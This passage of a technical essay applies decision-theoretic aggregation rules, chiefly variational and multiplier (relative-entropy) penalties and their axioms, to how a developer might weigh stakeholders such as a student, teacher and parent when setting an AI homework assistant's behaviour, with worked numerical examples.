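The cap also rises with the number of people who benefit. If reference weights are equal and everyone else in a group of n gains without limit, one person may lose up to θ log n. For a thousand people that is 6.9θ, so θ must be below about 0.145 for the cap to rule out even the largest possible loss on a 0–1 scale. A θ that looks cautious with three stakeholders may therefore do little to protect any one person in a large group.

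Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider it a serious disadvantage of a fixed-size cap that someone who starts below it can lose everything. They compare it with the Kolm–Atkinson function, which adds up y^(1−η)/(1−η), where η is its own coefficient of inequality aversion. For η above 1, that function protects a fixed fraction of Ana's income, which is half if η is 2 and about 70 per cent if η is 3. Their objection matters for incomes, where zero means destitution, but it matters less for normalised utilities, where 0 is only the worst feasible outcome for that person and may be a mild disappointment. The variational rule also excludes the Kolm–Atkinson function, because adding the same amount to everyone can change how that function ranks two options.

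### A use in city planning

The exponential form has already proved practical at large scale. In *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024) choose supermarket locations in a city to shorten residents' trips. Minimising the average distance can leave some people many miles from a shop, while the longest distance reflects only the residents who live farthest from one. They instead minimise the Kolm–Pollak equally distributed equivalent, which is the distance that would be as bad as the actual distribution if everyone had to travel it. For utilities, this kind of equivalent is the multiplier score with equal reference weights.

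The equivalent contains a logarithm and exponentials, which are awkward for the integer-programming software that planners use. But dropping the logarithm does not change which plan is best. Each neighbourhood is assigned to exactly one shop, so its exponential has one possible value per candidate site, and the computer can calculate them all in advance. The objective is then linear in the yes-or-no decisions. Horton and colleagues solved instances as large as New York City, with more than 200 million such decisions. Compared with plans that minimise the average, theirs made the worst-off residents much better off and came close to the best possible average. That supports using an intermediate θ, although travel distances share a common unit, unlike people's utilities for an AI system's behaviour.

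### Where the exponential comes from

The formula for relative entropy is so specific that it might seem to have been chosen only for convenience. In their 2006 paper, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini called multiplier preferences "essentially an analytically convenient specification" of variational preferences, and doubted that any meaningful axiom would single them out.

Strzalecki found that well-known axioms do so. He works in a setting where an act assigns a lottery, rather than a definite prize, to each state of the world. The decision maker knows the probabilities within each lottery but not those of the states. In this setting one can define second-order expected utility, which takes the expected utility of the lottery in each state, applies an increasing function g, and averages the results:

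V(f) = Σₛ q(s)·g(expected utility of f(s))

Strzalecki proves that multiplier preferences are exactly the overlap between this class and the variational class. A variational preference is a multiplier preference if and only if it satisfies three of Savage's axioms. P2, the sure-thing principle, requires that the ranking of two acts not depend on what they give in states where they agree. P4 requires that someone who prefers betting on one event to betting on another do so whatever the prize. P6, a technical condition, requires events of arbitrarily small probability.

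It is easiest to see why the overlap is so small with people in place of states. Suppose a developer ranks options by Σᵢ qᵢ·g(Uᵢ). If her rule is also variational, adding the same amount t to everybody's utility never changes the ranking. The weighted sums of g(U) and g(U + t) must then rank all options alike, which requires g(U + t) = a(t)·g(U) + b(t), where a and b may depend on t but not on U. Differentiating with respect to U gives g′(U + t) = a(t)·g′(U), so every step of size t multiplies the slope of g by the same factor, wherever the step begins. Only straight lines and exponentials have this property. A variational score is concave, which rules out exponentials that curve upwards and leaves −exp(−U/θ) and the straight line, which is the case of infinite θ.

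P6 cannot hold for three stakeholders because they cannot be divided into ever smaller groups, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. The argument above still applies because it starts from an additive rule.

The lotteries also restore the distinction between risk and ambiguity that disappears in Observation 1. Suppose the prize in Ellsberg's experiment has utility 1 and θ is 1. A bet on Urn II, which has 50 balls of each colour, is a lottery with known odds and scores 0.5. A bet on Urn I depends on an unknown state, and if q gives red and black equal probability, it scores −log(0.5 + 0.5·exp(−1)), or 0.38. Strzalecki suggests measuring θ by finding the sure payment that someone considers as good as each bet. Her payment for Urn II reveals her attitude to risk, and the gap between her payments for the two urns then reveals her θ.

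The same numbers can illustrate fairness between two stakeholders with equal reference weights. An option that gives one of them utility 1 and the other 0 scores 0.38. Tossing a fair coin for who gets the 1 scores 0.5, because each then has an expected utility of 0.5. The rule averages over chance for each person before applying the exponential, so it penalizes differences between people's expected utilities but not the risk each person faces.

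A developer who can't settle on one set of reference weights can use a generalisation that Strzalecki also analyses. She chooses a closed convex set of reference vectors and measures the penalty for μ from whichever vector gives the lowest relative entropy. An option's score is then its lowest multiplier score over the set. If she requires only that each person get a weight of at least 0.2, the worst reference vector for both P and Q puts 0.6 on C. At θ = 1, P then scores 0.412 and Q scores 0.570, so Q wins clearly instead of nearly tying with P.

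### A quadratic penalty

The squared distance from equal weights, which served as the first example of a penalty, belongs to a family that also has a reference vector and a single parameter:

φ(μ) = (θ/2)·Σᵢ (μᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ

The minimising weights are qᵢ·(1 + (m − Uᵢ)/θ), where m is the weighted average Σᵢ qᵢUᵢ, and the score is m − variance/(2θ). The earlier example is the case θ = 2/3. At θ = 0.5, P scores 0.538 and Q scores 0.583, compared with 0.531 and 0.583 under the multiplier rule. This scoring formula is the mean-variance criterion that Harry Markowitz and James Tobin made standard in finance. *Variational representation of preferences under ambiguity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2004) lists it among the special cases of its model.

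The mean-variance formula works only while no weight comes out negative, which requires that nobody's utility is more than θ above the average. On P, A's utility is 0.267 above the average. At θ = 0.25, A's minimising weight is therefore 0, and raising A's utility from 0.9 to 1 does not change P's score. Using the mean-variance formula outside its range would be worse, because A's gain would lower P's score from 0.442 to 0.436. Under the multiplier rule, the same gain raises the score from 0.439 to 0.444. The slope of μ log(μ/q) is infinitely steep at 0, so everyone with positive reference weight keeps a positive minimising weight. Any gain to such a person therefore raises the score, and the rule satisfies Harsanyi's version of the Pareto principle without a minimum weight for anybody.

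The two penalties also differ in whether people unaffected by a decision can influence it. Suppose policy F gives A a utility of 0.9 and B 0.25, policy G gives them 0.5 each, and C has the same utility under both. With the squared penalty from the earlier example, the developer picks G if C's utility is 0.1 (0.340 to 0.326) but F if it is 1 (0.634 to 0.625). Under the multiplier rule, C adds the same term to both exponential sums, so C's utility cannot influence the choice, which is the sure-thing principle applied to people.

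Whether that is an advantage depends on one's view of fairness. Someone who cares about how A and B compare with the rest of the group may want C's position to matter. In practice, the property clearly helps a developer, because she can compare two policies without estimating the utilities of people who are indifferent between them.

### A hard limit on relative entropy

Hansen and Sargent also studied a rule that limits relative entropy. The developer chooses a number η and scores each option by its lowest weighted sum of utilities over all weight vectors μ with R(μ‖q) ≤ η. This is a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, so halving all the utilities never changes the ranking.

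The two are closely related for any single option. Hansen and colleagues show that θ acts as the Lagrange multiplier on the limit, hence the name "multiplier". If K(η) is an option's score when the limit is η, its multiplier score is the lowest value of K(η) + θη over all η. For P at θ = 1, that value is 0.583, reached at η = 0.052, where K is 0.531.

However, the η that matches a given θ differs between options. At θ = 1, the minimising weights for Q have a relative entropy of only 0.0003, because Q's utilities are so similar that moving further from equal weights would add more to the penalty than it would subtract from the weighted sum. A hard limit of η = 0.052 allows equally large departures for both policies. Q is then clearly ahead, scoring 0.576 to P's 0.531, whereas the two nearly tied under the multiplier rule. With a hard limit, the developer would choose P only if η were below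 about 0.015.

She can state a boundary once and know exactly which weight vectors she is guarding against. But it brings back the sharp cut-off that the penalty was meant to avoid, and she has to solve for the worst weights separately for each option. Strzalecki notes that economists mostly use the penalty in applied work because it is easier to analyse.

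## The axioms that lead to the variational rule

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini justified their penalty with axioms about one person who does not know the probabilities. A rule that weighs several people against each other needs a separate justification, and Kurata and Nakamura provide one with six conditions on how a group's ranking should depend on its members' preferences. According to Theorem 6 in the 2025 version of their paper, the rules that satisfy all six are exactly the variational rules.

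### A planner without probabilities of her own

Harsanyi's theorem concerns one group with one set of preferences. Kurata and Nakamura use Yves Sprumont's framework, in which the developer needs one rule for every problem she might face. A problem consists of a set of feasible outcomes and a preference ranking for each person, and the group is the same in every problem. The options are acts, which assign an outcome to each state of the world. Each person ranks acts by expected utility, using their own utilities and probabilities. The rule must produce a complete and transitive ranking of the acts for every problem. Comparing these rankings across problems shows how much each person counts, which cannot be determined from a single problem.

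The developer's own ranking does not have to maximise expected utility. Under Mongin's 1995 theorem, which assumes that it does, she had to settle on one set of probabilities before adding up utilities. Here she does not choose any probabilities. The Uᵢ(f) in the variational formula is the expected utility that person i calculates from their own beliefs.

### The six axioms

The Pareto principle requires the developer to find f at least as good as g if everyone does, and to strictly prefer f if everyone strictly prefers it. This is weaker than Harsanyi's version because she may still be indifferent when some people gain and nobody loses, so maximin satisfies it. The principle ensures that her score depends only on people's utilities and never falls when all of them rise.

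Continuity rules out jumps in the ranking. Leximin, which breaks maximin's ties by looking at the second-worst-off person and then the third, violates it. Under leximin, an option that gives two people 0.501 and 0.55 beats one that gives them 0.5 and 0.6. The first option still wins if its 0.501 drops to 0.5001, but loses if it drops to 0.5. With continuity, the developer can express her ranking as a numerical score that small errors change only slightly.

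Independence of inessential expansion requires that adding a new outcome not change the ranking of the old options if no stakeholder finds it better than their best existing outcome or worse than their worst. Suppose the homework assistant could also show a worked solution to a similar exercise, and the student, the teacher and the parent each place this between their best and worst outcomes. The developer must then rank the full solution, hints and refusal as before.

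This axiom leads to 0–1 normalisation. We can take two unrelated problems, such as a homework policy and a canteen menu, for people with the same beliefs and merge their lists of outcomes so that each person's best outcomes from both lists tie at 1 and the worst tie at 0. The merger gives nobody a new best or worst outcome, so the developer's ranking within each list stays the same. If a homework policy and a menu give everyone the same normalised utilities, everyone is indifferent between them and, by the Pareto principle, so is the developer. She must therefore rank policies and menus by the same function of normalised utilities.

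Weak preference for mixing requires that, for any two outcomes, tossing a fair coin between them is at least as good as one of the two. The coin can be any event that everyone considers 50 per cent likely, and such an event exists even when people's beliefs differ. Suppose the student gets utility 1 from the full solution and 0 from refusal, and the teacher the reverse. If the developer scored options by their highest weighted sum over all weight vectors, each outcome would score 1 and the coin toss only 0.5, which the axiom forbids. This is why the formula uses a minimum rather than a maximum. A fixed weighted sum also satisfies the axiom, because the axiom allows the developer to be indifferent between the toss and the outcomes.

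Belief irrelevance requires the ranking of outcomes that are certain to depend on people's utilities for them, not on their beliefs. If the teacher changes her mind about how hard the exam will be, but not about how much she likes hints and refusals, the developer's ranking of the two must stay the same. The developer therefore cannot give someone less weight for holding strange beliefs. The axiom mentions only outcomes that are certain, but any list of utilities that an uncertain option gives people could also come from a certain outcome in another problem. Together with the earlier axioms, it makes the developer use the same penalty whatever people believe.

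The last axiom, weak restricted certainty independence, covers only problems in which everyone has the same tastes. Suppose A, B and C care only about whether the student passes an exam. They put his chance of passing at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 respectively under policy P, and at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55 under policy Q. All three also think there is an even chance that the school will cancel the exam and either pass every student or fail every student. The axiom requires the developer to rank P and Q the same way whether cancellation means a pass or a fail. Compared with a fail, a pass adds 0.5 to the utility of each of A, B and C under either policy, so in effect the axiom requires that equal gains for all never change a ranking.

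A rule that multiplies people's utilities satisfies the other five axioms but not this one. It ranks a utility of 0.42 for each of two people above 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, because the products are 0.176 and 0.16. If both people gain 0.2, the products become 0.384 and 0.4, and the order reverses.

### From the axioms to the formula

Let an option's score W be the level t at which the developer finds the option exactly as good as giving everyone t. The Pareto principle and continuity guarantee that exactly one such level exists. W rises by s if everyone gains s, by the equal-gain property.

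It follows that W is concave. Suppose F scores a and G scores b, which is lower. Give everyone an extra a − b under G, so that it also scores a. By the mixing axiom, an even mixture of F and the improved G scores at least a. That mixture is the even mixture of F and the original G, plus (a − b)/2 for everybody. So the original mixture scores at least a − (a − b)/2, which is the average of a and b. (Options near the ends of the utility scale need an extra step.)

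Now define the penalty as the largest gap between score and weighted sum, over all lists of utilities u:

φ(μ) = max over u of [W(u) − Σᵢ μᵢuᵢ]

By this definition, W(u) is never above the weighted sum plus the penalty. It also equals that total for at least one weight vector. A concave function has, at every point, a plane that touches it there and is nowhere below it. The slopes of this plane are non-negative, because W never falls when utilities rise. They sum to 1, because an equal gain for all raises W by exactly that gain. The slopes are therefore a weight vector, and at that vector the total equals the score:

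W(u) = min over μ of [Σᵢ μᵢuᵢ + φ(μ)]

Since giving everyone 0 scores 0, the lowest penalty is 0, as the variational rule requires.

The use of belief irrelevance in this derivation is more questionable than the algebra. The exam example involves people who want the same thing but disagree about the facts, and belief irrelevance extends the conclusion to people who want different things. A developer could reasonably think that a general improvement should not change how she treats factual disagreement, but doubt that the same holds for conflicts of interest.

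### Stronger axioms and narrower rules

Kurata and Nakamura obtain the special cases of the variational rule by changing only the axioms on independence and mixing. All the rules below also satisfy the Pareto principle, continuity, independence of inessential expansion and belief irrelevance.

| Rule | Independence axiom | Mixing axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Variational rule (Theorem 6) | Weak restricted certainty independence | Weak preference for mixing |
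| Lowest weighted sum over a set of weights (Theorem 1) | Restricted certainty independence | Weak preference for mixing |
| Relative utilitarianism (Theorem 2) | Certainty independence | None needed |
| Maximin (Theorem 3) | None needed | Strong preference for mixing |

Restricted certainty independence also prevents the ranking from depending on how likely the cancellation is. With the squared penalty, the ranking does depend on this, since halving all the utilities switches the developer's choice from Q to P. Under the stronger axiom, halving all the utilities must halve every score, so the penalty can only be 0 or infinite.

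Full certainty independence drops the condition that everyone has the same tastes. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, a sure outcome has the same payoff in every state, so mixing it into two options cannot even out one of them more than the other. But a sure outcome for a group can strongly favour one member. Suppose a developer who uses maximin prefers (0.4, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.2), where the numbers are the utilities of A and B. If each option is mixed half and half with an outcome that gives A 0 and B 1, they become (0.2, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.6) respectively. She now prefers the second, because the added outcome compensates B for the earlier inequality. This reversal does not seem irrational. Only a fixed weighted sum avoids such reversals in all cases, which is why the axiom leads to relative utilitarianism. Kurata and Nakamura therefore have good reason to restrict it to common tastes.

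Strong preference for mixing extends the coin-toss axiom to bets on any event, including those whose probability people dispute. Suppose x gives A a utility of 0.9 and B 0.2, while y gives each of them 0.3. The developer chooses an event that A considers almost impossible and B almost certain, and will implement x if it happens and y if it doesn't. A then expects about 0.3 and B about 0.2, so each expects roughly the lower of their two utilities. The axiom still requires the developer to find this bet at least as good as one of the two options. She must therefore ignore either A's gain from 0.3 to 0.9 or B's gain from 0.2 to 0.3, and under maximin she ignores A's.

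However, Theorem 3 needs one more axiom than the five listed in the 2025 version. A rule that scores every option by B's utility alone satisfies all five, because B's expected utility from a bet always lies between B's utilities from its two outcomes. Adding anonymity, which requires the ranking to stay the same when two people's preferences are swapped, rules out such dictatorships and makes the theorem hold.

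### Unanimity for opposite reasons

The Pareto principle is questionable when people hold different beliefs, although it seems the safest of the six axioms. Suppose the student wants to do less homework and the teacher wants him to do more. An assistant that gives hints will either save him work or draw him into extra exercises. He thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will save him work, and she thinks the chance is 20 per cent. Each therefore expects a utility of 0.8 from the assistant, against 0.6 for leaving things as they are. Every variational rule gives the assistant 0.8 and favours it.

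Yet one of the two is sure to get their worst outcome. If they agreed on any probability q of saving work, their utilities would be q and 1 − q, which average 0.5. A developer whose penalty is 0 at equal weights would then score the assistant at 0.5 or less and reject it, although she accepts it when they disagree.

Mongin (2015) calls such agreement "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. In his example, the people of a small traditional country all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some expect it to end their old way of life, and hope it will. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. Mongin argues that a preference can bind an observer only through the reasons for it, and here the reasons conflict. He concludes that unanimity gives the observer no case for building the bridge, not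 that she should oppose it. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example. Supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds voting rule, because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it.

Mongin shows that in Savage's model, two people who assign different probabilities to events and disagree about one pair of outcomes will agree spuriously on infinitely many choices. Kurata and Nakamura's framework allows these disagreements.

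They reply, following Sprumont, that it would be a mistake to reject a rule merely because it satisfies the Pareto principle. In Savage's theory, a person's probabilities are whatever weights on states best explain her choices. She may put a high weight on rain in a drought-stricken region because it matters so much to her, without thinking it likely. If so, two people with different "probabilities" need not disagree about any fact, and their unanimity may be genuine.

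This reply works when choices are the only evidence of people's beliefs. It is much weaker for the homework assistant, where the student and the teacher disagree about something that a trial in a few classes could settle. It also weakens the case for belief irrelevance, because if people's probabilities partly express what they consider important, the developer has less reason to ignore those probabilities when setting the weights.

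Mongin considers a narrower principle, under which unanimity counts only when people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind it. This removes the impossibility he proved in 1995, but he finds that people can agree on both and still mislead an observer. Suppose 5 per cent of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. The observer wants to know whether they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew white puts the chance at 5 per cent, because the other person must also have drawn white. Someone who drew black puts it at 95 per cent. If both report 5 per cent, both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

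*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a related problem, which it calls "complementary ignorance". In a three-horse race, one person may know that horse 1 cannot win and another may know that horse 2 cannot. Each may give horse 3 an even chance, although together they know enough to be sure that it will win. The paper applies its unanimity condition only to acts on which beliefs agree, and the resulting rule averages people's beliefs before adding up their normalised utilities. In the homework assistant example, the average probability of saving work is 50 per cent. The student and the teacher each have an expected utility of 0.5, and the rule chooses the status quo, which scores 0.6.

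A developer can do something similar with the variational rule by calculating everyone's expected utility from one set of probabilities. She should first let people share what they know. In Mongin's urn example, the two people correct their estimates as soon as they hear each other's. But using a single set of probabilities undermines the derivation of the rule. People with the same tastes and beliefs have the same utility from every option, so weak restricted certainty independence no longer restricts how she treats inequality. She can still use the formula, but she has to assume directly that equal gains for all leave her ranking unchanged.

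### Tossing the coin again

Weak preference for mixing comes from a paradox that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967. Suppose a school has one licence for a tutoring assistant, and two students, A and B, want it equally. Whoever gets it has utility 1 and the other has 0. With equal weights, a weighted sum scores 0.5 whether the school gives the licence to A, gives it to B, or tosses a coin. Many people think the toss is fairer. The multiplier rule with θ = 1 also ranks the toss higher, scoring it at 0.5 and either direct award at 0.38.

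A developer who prefers the toss has to give up Savage's sure-thing principle for states of the world. Call the awards x and y, and suppose she is indifferent between them but prefers "x if heads, y if tails" to y. Both options give y if the coin lands tails, so by the sure-thing principle her preference must stay the same when x replaces y there. She must therefore prefer x to "y if heads, x if tails". Since she is indifferent between x and y, she must also prefer the first toss to the second. But A and B are both indifferent between the two tosses, so by the Pareto principle she must be too.

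If A wins the coin toss, giving A the licence scores 0.38, while tossing again scores 0.5. A developer who applies the rule afresh will therefore toss again. The same comparison arises after every toss, whoever wins, so she never awards the licence.

Her best reply is that B has already had a fair chance. The rule evaluates complete plans by the prospects they give people before any chance event, and the plan "toss once and hand over the licence" scores 0.5. Tossing again only if A wins would be a different and less fair plan, because it would give A only a 25 per cent chance overall. If she tossed again whoever won, the first toss would have no effect. She should therefore choose a plan once and carry it out.

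This answers the objection that the developer would keep tossing coins forever, but it makes her choice depend on history. Two developers who face the same students and the same licence may have to act differently because one has already tossed a coin and the other hasn't. The developer also has to decide when the relevant history begins, which the axioms don't specify. B might argue that A was lucky long before the toss, because A's parents could afford tutors.

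Repetition makes the reply more convincing. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) justifies fairness in expectation by treating one allocation as a decision that recurs many times. If A and B have equal chances of winning a licence each week, over time each will win about half the licences. An assistant that meets the same users repeatedly resembles this case, but one that makes a single irreversible decision does not.

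The developer could instead judge fairness after the toss, by scoring each possible result and averaging the scores. The toss then scores 0.38, the same as a direct award, and she has no reason to repeat it. But if the school could share the licence in a way that gives each student 0.45, she would choose sharing, even though both students prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 0.5. She would be overruling a unanimous preference when nobody disputes the odds. Mongin and Pivato explain that a planner can respect unanimity both before and after the uncertainty resolves if the probabilities are known, but not in general if people form their own. The licence example shows that even with known odds, a developer who values equality has to choose whether to judge fairness before or after the toss. Kurata and Nakamura choose to judge it before.

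### Equal gains and attitudes to inequality

Under the equal-gain property, the developer's attitude to inequality stays the same when everyone gains or loses the same amount. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, dispute this with evidence from medical triage. Hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, but in a crisis many guidelines give priority to those most likely to survive. New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines, for instance, aim to save the most lives.

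Their rule takes the lowest weighted sum over a set of weight vectors, and the set grows with welfare. At very low welfare it contains only equal weights, and at the highest it contains every weight vector. The definition is circular, since the set depends on the welfare level v and v depends on the set. They solve it by looking for a v that is consistent with itself. In their simplest version, v is a blend of the average utility m and the lowest utility l, with a weight of v on the lowest:

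v = (1 − v)·m + v·l, so v = m/(1 + m − l)

Suppose vulnerable patients have a 10 per cent chance of survival, stronger patients have a 50 per cent chance, and a ventilator doubles either chance. If there are ventilators for a fifth of all patients, the planner treats vulnerable patients first when they make up less than 15 per cent of all patients. If vulnerable patients make up more than that, the planner treats stronger patients first.

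The same formula can reverse a choice when everyone gains the same amount under both options, which no variational rule can do. Suppose F gives two people utilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and G gives both 0.24. F scores 0.3/1.2, or 0.25, and G scores 0.24, so F is chosen. If everyone gains 0.4 under both options, F scores 0.7/1.2, or about 0.58, and G scores 0.64, so G is chosen.

The conflict is only partial. The main axiom of Echenique and colleagues, downwards homotheticity, requires that a society that prefers an unequal option to an equal one keep that preference when all utilities shrink in proportion. Every variational rule satisfies this axiom because its score is concave and equals 0 when everybody gets 0. Halving all utilities therefore reduces an equal option's score by exactly half and an unequal option's score by at most half. So a developer who uses the rule tolerates more inequality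 when all utilities shrink in proportion, but not when everybody loses the same amount.

Triage is also an imperfect guide to normalised utilities, because a low utility need not mean a crisis. If every stakeholder has a utility of 0.2, the developer cannot tell whether she faces an emergency or a dull set of options.

People also disagree about which way attitudes should change. Echenique and colleagues also analyse the opposite case, in which the worst-off get more weight as welfare falls, and apply it to spending on education and to income inequality. Xue (2012), in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, describes a similar pattern for one person who does not know the probabilities. Suppose an urn holds 33 red balls and 67 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if its colour is drawn. Someone with no other money may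 bet on red, whose probability she knows, but bet on black once she has $10,000. If she is neutral towards risk, variational preferences require the same choice at both levels of wealth.

Xue allows the switch by weakening the independence axiom. If an uncertain option is at least as good as a sure one, it must remain so after a common improvement, but a common loss may reverse the ranking. The penalty then depends on expected utility as well as on the probabilities. With people in place of states, the formula becomes

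W(f) = min over μ of [Σᵢ μᵢUᵢ(f) + φ(Σᵢ μᵢUᵢ(f), μ)]

where the penalty for a given weight vector never falls as the weighted sum rises. If the penalty does not depend on the weighted sum, this is the variational rule. Otherwise, unreasonable weights become harder to justify as people become better off, so the developer tolerates more inequality in good times, which is the reverse of triage. Xue notes that one can obtain the case of increasing aversion in the same way.

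Xue's theorem does not apply directly to stakeholders' utilities, because it assumes that utilities have no upper or lower limit, and 0–1 normalisation imposes both. A developer who adopted the formula anyway would have to specify a penalty for every weight vector at every level of welfare.

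## Whether the penalty expresses uncertainty about weights

A developer who satisfies the axioms ranks options as if she had a penalty φ, but the axioms do not determine what φ represents. The most natural interpretation is that it represents her doubt about the weights. Kurata and Nakamura describe φ(μ) as how unreasonable the planner thinks it is to consider the weight vector μ. This interpretation suits a developer who cannot decide how much the student, the teacher and the parent should count. She can call equal weights reasonable, a weight of 0.6 on the teacher less so, and a weight of 0.95 on the student absurd, without saying how probable any of them is. Taking the minimum then makes her cautious, because it favours options that do tolerably well under every weighting she takes seriously.

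However, she has to do more than rank the weight vectors by how reasonable they are. Doubling the squared-distance penalty switches her choice from policy Q (utilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55 for A, B and C) to policy P (0.9, 0.8 and 0.2), although the ranking stays the same. The two penalties differ in how much utility she would give up to guard against a given vector, which depends on her caution as well as her doubts. A low penalty on a vector may mean that she finds it plausible, or that she finds it implausible but is very cautious.

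### Averaging over possible weights

Suppose the developer does have probabilities for the weights. She thinks the student's weight should be either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal chance, and that the teacher and the parent should share the rest equally. If she scores an option by its expected weighted sum, only the mean weights matter, because the utilities do not depend on which weights are right:

E[Σᵢ μᵢUᵢ] = Σᵢ E[μᵢ]·Uᵢ

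For the homework assistant, the weighted sums are:

| | Student 0.2 | Student 0.6 | Average of the two | Student 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Hints | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

She makes the same choice as a developer who is certain that the student's weight is 0.4. She would also make it if she were torn between 0 and 0.8.

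A point of weighted sum may not mean the same thing under different weightings. To correct for this, she could first rescale the scores under each weighting so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0. She would still be using one fixed set of weights, with the student's effective weight at 0.39 instead of 0.4.

In a one-off choice, doubt about the weights justifies a penalty only if the developer is averse to that doubt, as most of Ellsberg's subjects were averse to the urn with unknown proportions. That aversion itself needs a defence. The best defence may be that she has to answer to people who disagree about the weights and wants a policy that none of them will find terrible.

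The spread does matter if she can learn the right weights before she acts. She would then choose hints if the student's weight was 0.2 and the full solution if it was 0.6. Her expected score would be the average of 0.68 and 0.64, or 0.66, compared with 0.61 if she chooses now. She should be willing to give up as much as 0.05 of that score to find out first, or to build an assistant that she can reconfigure later. A developer who is sure of 0.4 has no such reason to wait. Evidence can resolve only some of the uncertainty, though. The contract with the school may show whether the parent is a client, but no document will show how much a parent's wish for hints ought to count against a teacher's need to know what her class has understood.

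### Caution or concern for equality

Under the multiplier rule, caution about the weights and a concern for equality lead to the same choices, and something similar is true of every variational rule. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, use a standard definition of comparative caution: one person is more uncertainty averse than another if, whenever the first finds an uncertain option at least as good as a sure payoff, the second does too. Lowering the penalty makes a decision maker more averse in this sense. When we aggregate utilities, people take the place of states of the world, so a sure payoff becomes an option that gives everyone the same utility. A developer with a lower penalty is therefore less willing to accept unequal utilities in place of equal ones.

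Kurata and Nakamura use both readings, explaining φ in terms of reasonableness but attributing the minimum to the planner's egalitarian attitude. *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (2025) studies related rules that take the lowest weighted sum over a set of weight vectors, and interprets the size of the set as the planner's aversion to inequality.

Choices between lists of utilities cannot show whether the developer's caution comes from doubt about the weights or from dislike of inequality, so she needs other evidence. With θ at 0.25, she preferred Q to P by 0.582 to 0.439. Suppose the school's governors, whose authority everyone accepts, then ruled that A, B and C count equally. If her caution came from doubt, the ruling would remove it, and she should switch to P, whose weighted sum at equal weights is 0.633 to Q's 0.583. If she still preferred Q, that would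 show that she cares about C's low utility for its own sake. She could also ask herself whether she would have paid for the ruling, since someone who was already sure of the weights and only disliked inequality would have paid nothing.

The inequalities she minds also help show whether her penalty expresses uncertainty about weights. Suppose she is sure that A and B should count equally and is unsure only about C. Her penalty should then be infinite for every weight vector that gives A and B different weights. An option that gives A, B and C utilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 has a weighted sum of 0.5 at all the remaining vectors, and so does an option that gives each of them 0.5, so she should be indifferent between the two. The multiplier rule with equal reference weights and θ = 0.25 scores them at 0.32 and 0.50. If that difference seems right to her, she is reacting to the gap between A and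 B, although she has no doubts about their relative weights. The multiplier rule applies the same θ to every gap between people, which fits a concern for equality better than it fits most doubts about weights.

### A party of doubtful standing

This kind of caution always favours whoever does badly, including people who may have no claim to be considered. Suppose a company that sells model answers complains that the homework assistant is ruining its business and demands a say. The developer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the company's interests should count for nothing, and a 20 per cent chance that they should count as much as those of the student, the teacher and the parent each do, giving the company a weight of 0.25. She uses the mean, 0.05, as the company's reference weight and divides the other 0.95 equally among the other three. She can offer a plain assistant, which gives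 the company a utility of 0 and everyone else 0.8, or one that advertises the company's products, which gives the company 0.4 and everyone else 0.65.

At θ = 0.25, the company's minimising weight for the plain assistant is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95·exp(−0.8/0.25)) ≈ 0.56

The company's share has risen from 5 to 56 per cent, more than twice what it would deserve if its claim were entirely valid. The plain assistant scores 0.606 and the one with advertisements scores 0.629, so the developer inserts the advertisements. Yet the plain assistant has the higher weighted sum under both of her hypotheses, by 0.8 to 0.65 if the company counts for nothing and by 0.6 to 0.588 if it counts fully.

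Her main doubt was that even 0.05 might be too much weight for the company. That possibility doesn't affect the minimum for the plain assistant, because moving weight away from the company would raise the weighted sum. Only the possibility that the company deserves more weight affects it.

She can correct this through φ by making the penalty infinite for every weight vector that gives the company more than 0.25. The plain assistant then scores 0.656, while the advertising one stays at 0.629 because its minimising weight on the company was only 0.13. If she prefers a gradual limit, she can add a term to the relative-entropy penalty, for instance 0.5 for each unit of weight on the company above 0.05. The company's minimising weight for the plain assistant then falls to 0.15, and the plain assistant scores 0.748 against 0.638 for the advertising one. Both penalties are convex, so the rule is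 still variational.

But the remedy has to single out the company, because the same cap on everybody would also weaken the protection of a student whom the assistant serves badly. The developer must therefore decide whose standing is doubtful before the penalty can reflect that doubt, and any rule for admitting principals requires the same decision.

### A penalty calculated from probabilities

Another approach is to write down the hypotheses about the weights and derive the penalty from them. In the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff and colleagues proposed in 2005 for unknown probabilities, the decision maker calculates an option's expected utility under each probability distribution she considers possible, applies a concave function, and averages the results using a second layer of probabilities. For weights, let π be the developer's probability distribution over weight vectors. With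 an exponential as the concave function, the score is

W(f) = −θ log E_π[exp(−Σᵢ μᵢUᵢ(f)/θ)]

The developer is now averse to variation in the weighted sum across her hypotheses. If she is certain of the weights, the score is just the weighted sum, so θ measures only her attitude to doubt, not to inequality. In the company's case, the plain assistant's weighted sum is 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0.6 with probability 0.2. At θ = 0.25 it scores 0.745, and the advertising assistant scores 0.636. The company's marginal weight is then 9 per cent of the total, and it cannot exceed 25 per cent however small θ is.

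This score also has the variational form. By the algebra that gives the multiplier rule its closed form, W(f) equals the lowest value of the expected weighted sum under ν plus θ·R(ν‖π), where ν can be any other probability distribution over weight vectors. The expected weighted sum depends only on the mean weights under ν. So the score is the minimum over μ of Σᵢ μᵢUᵢ(f) + φ(μ), with

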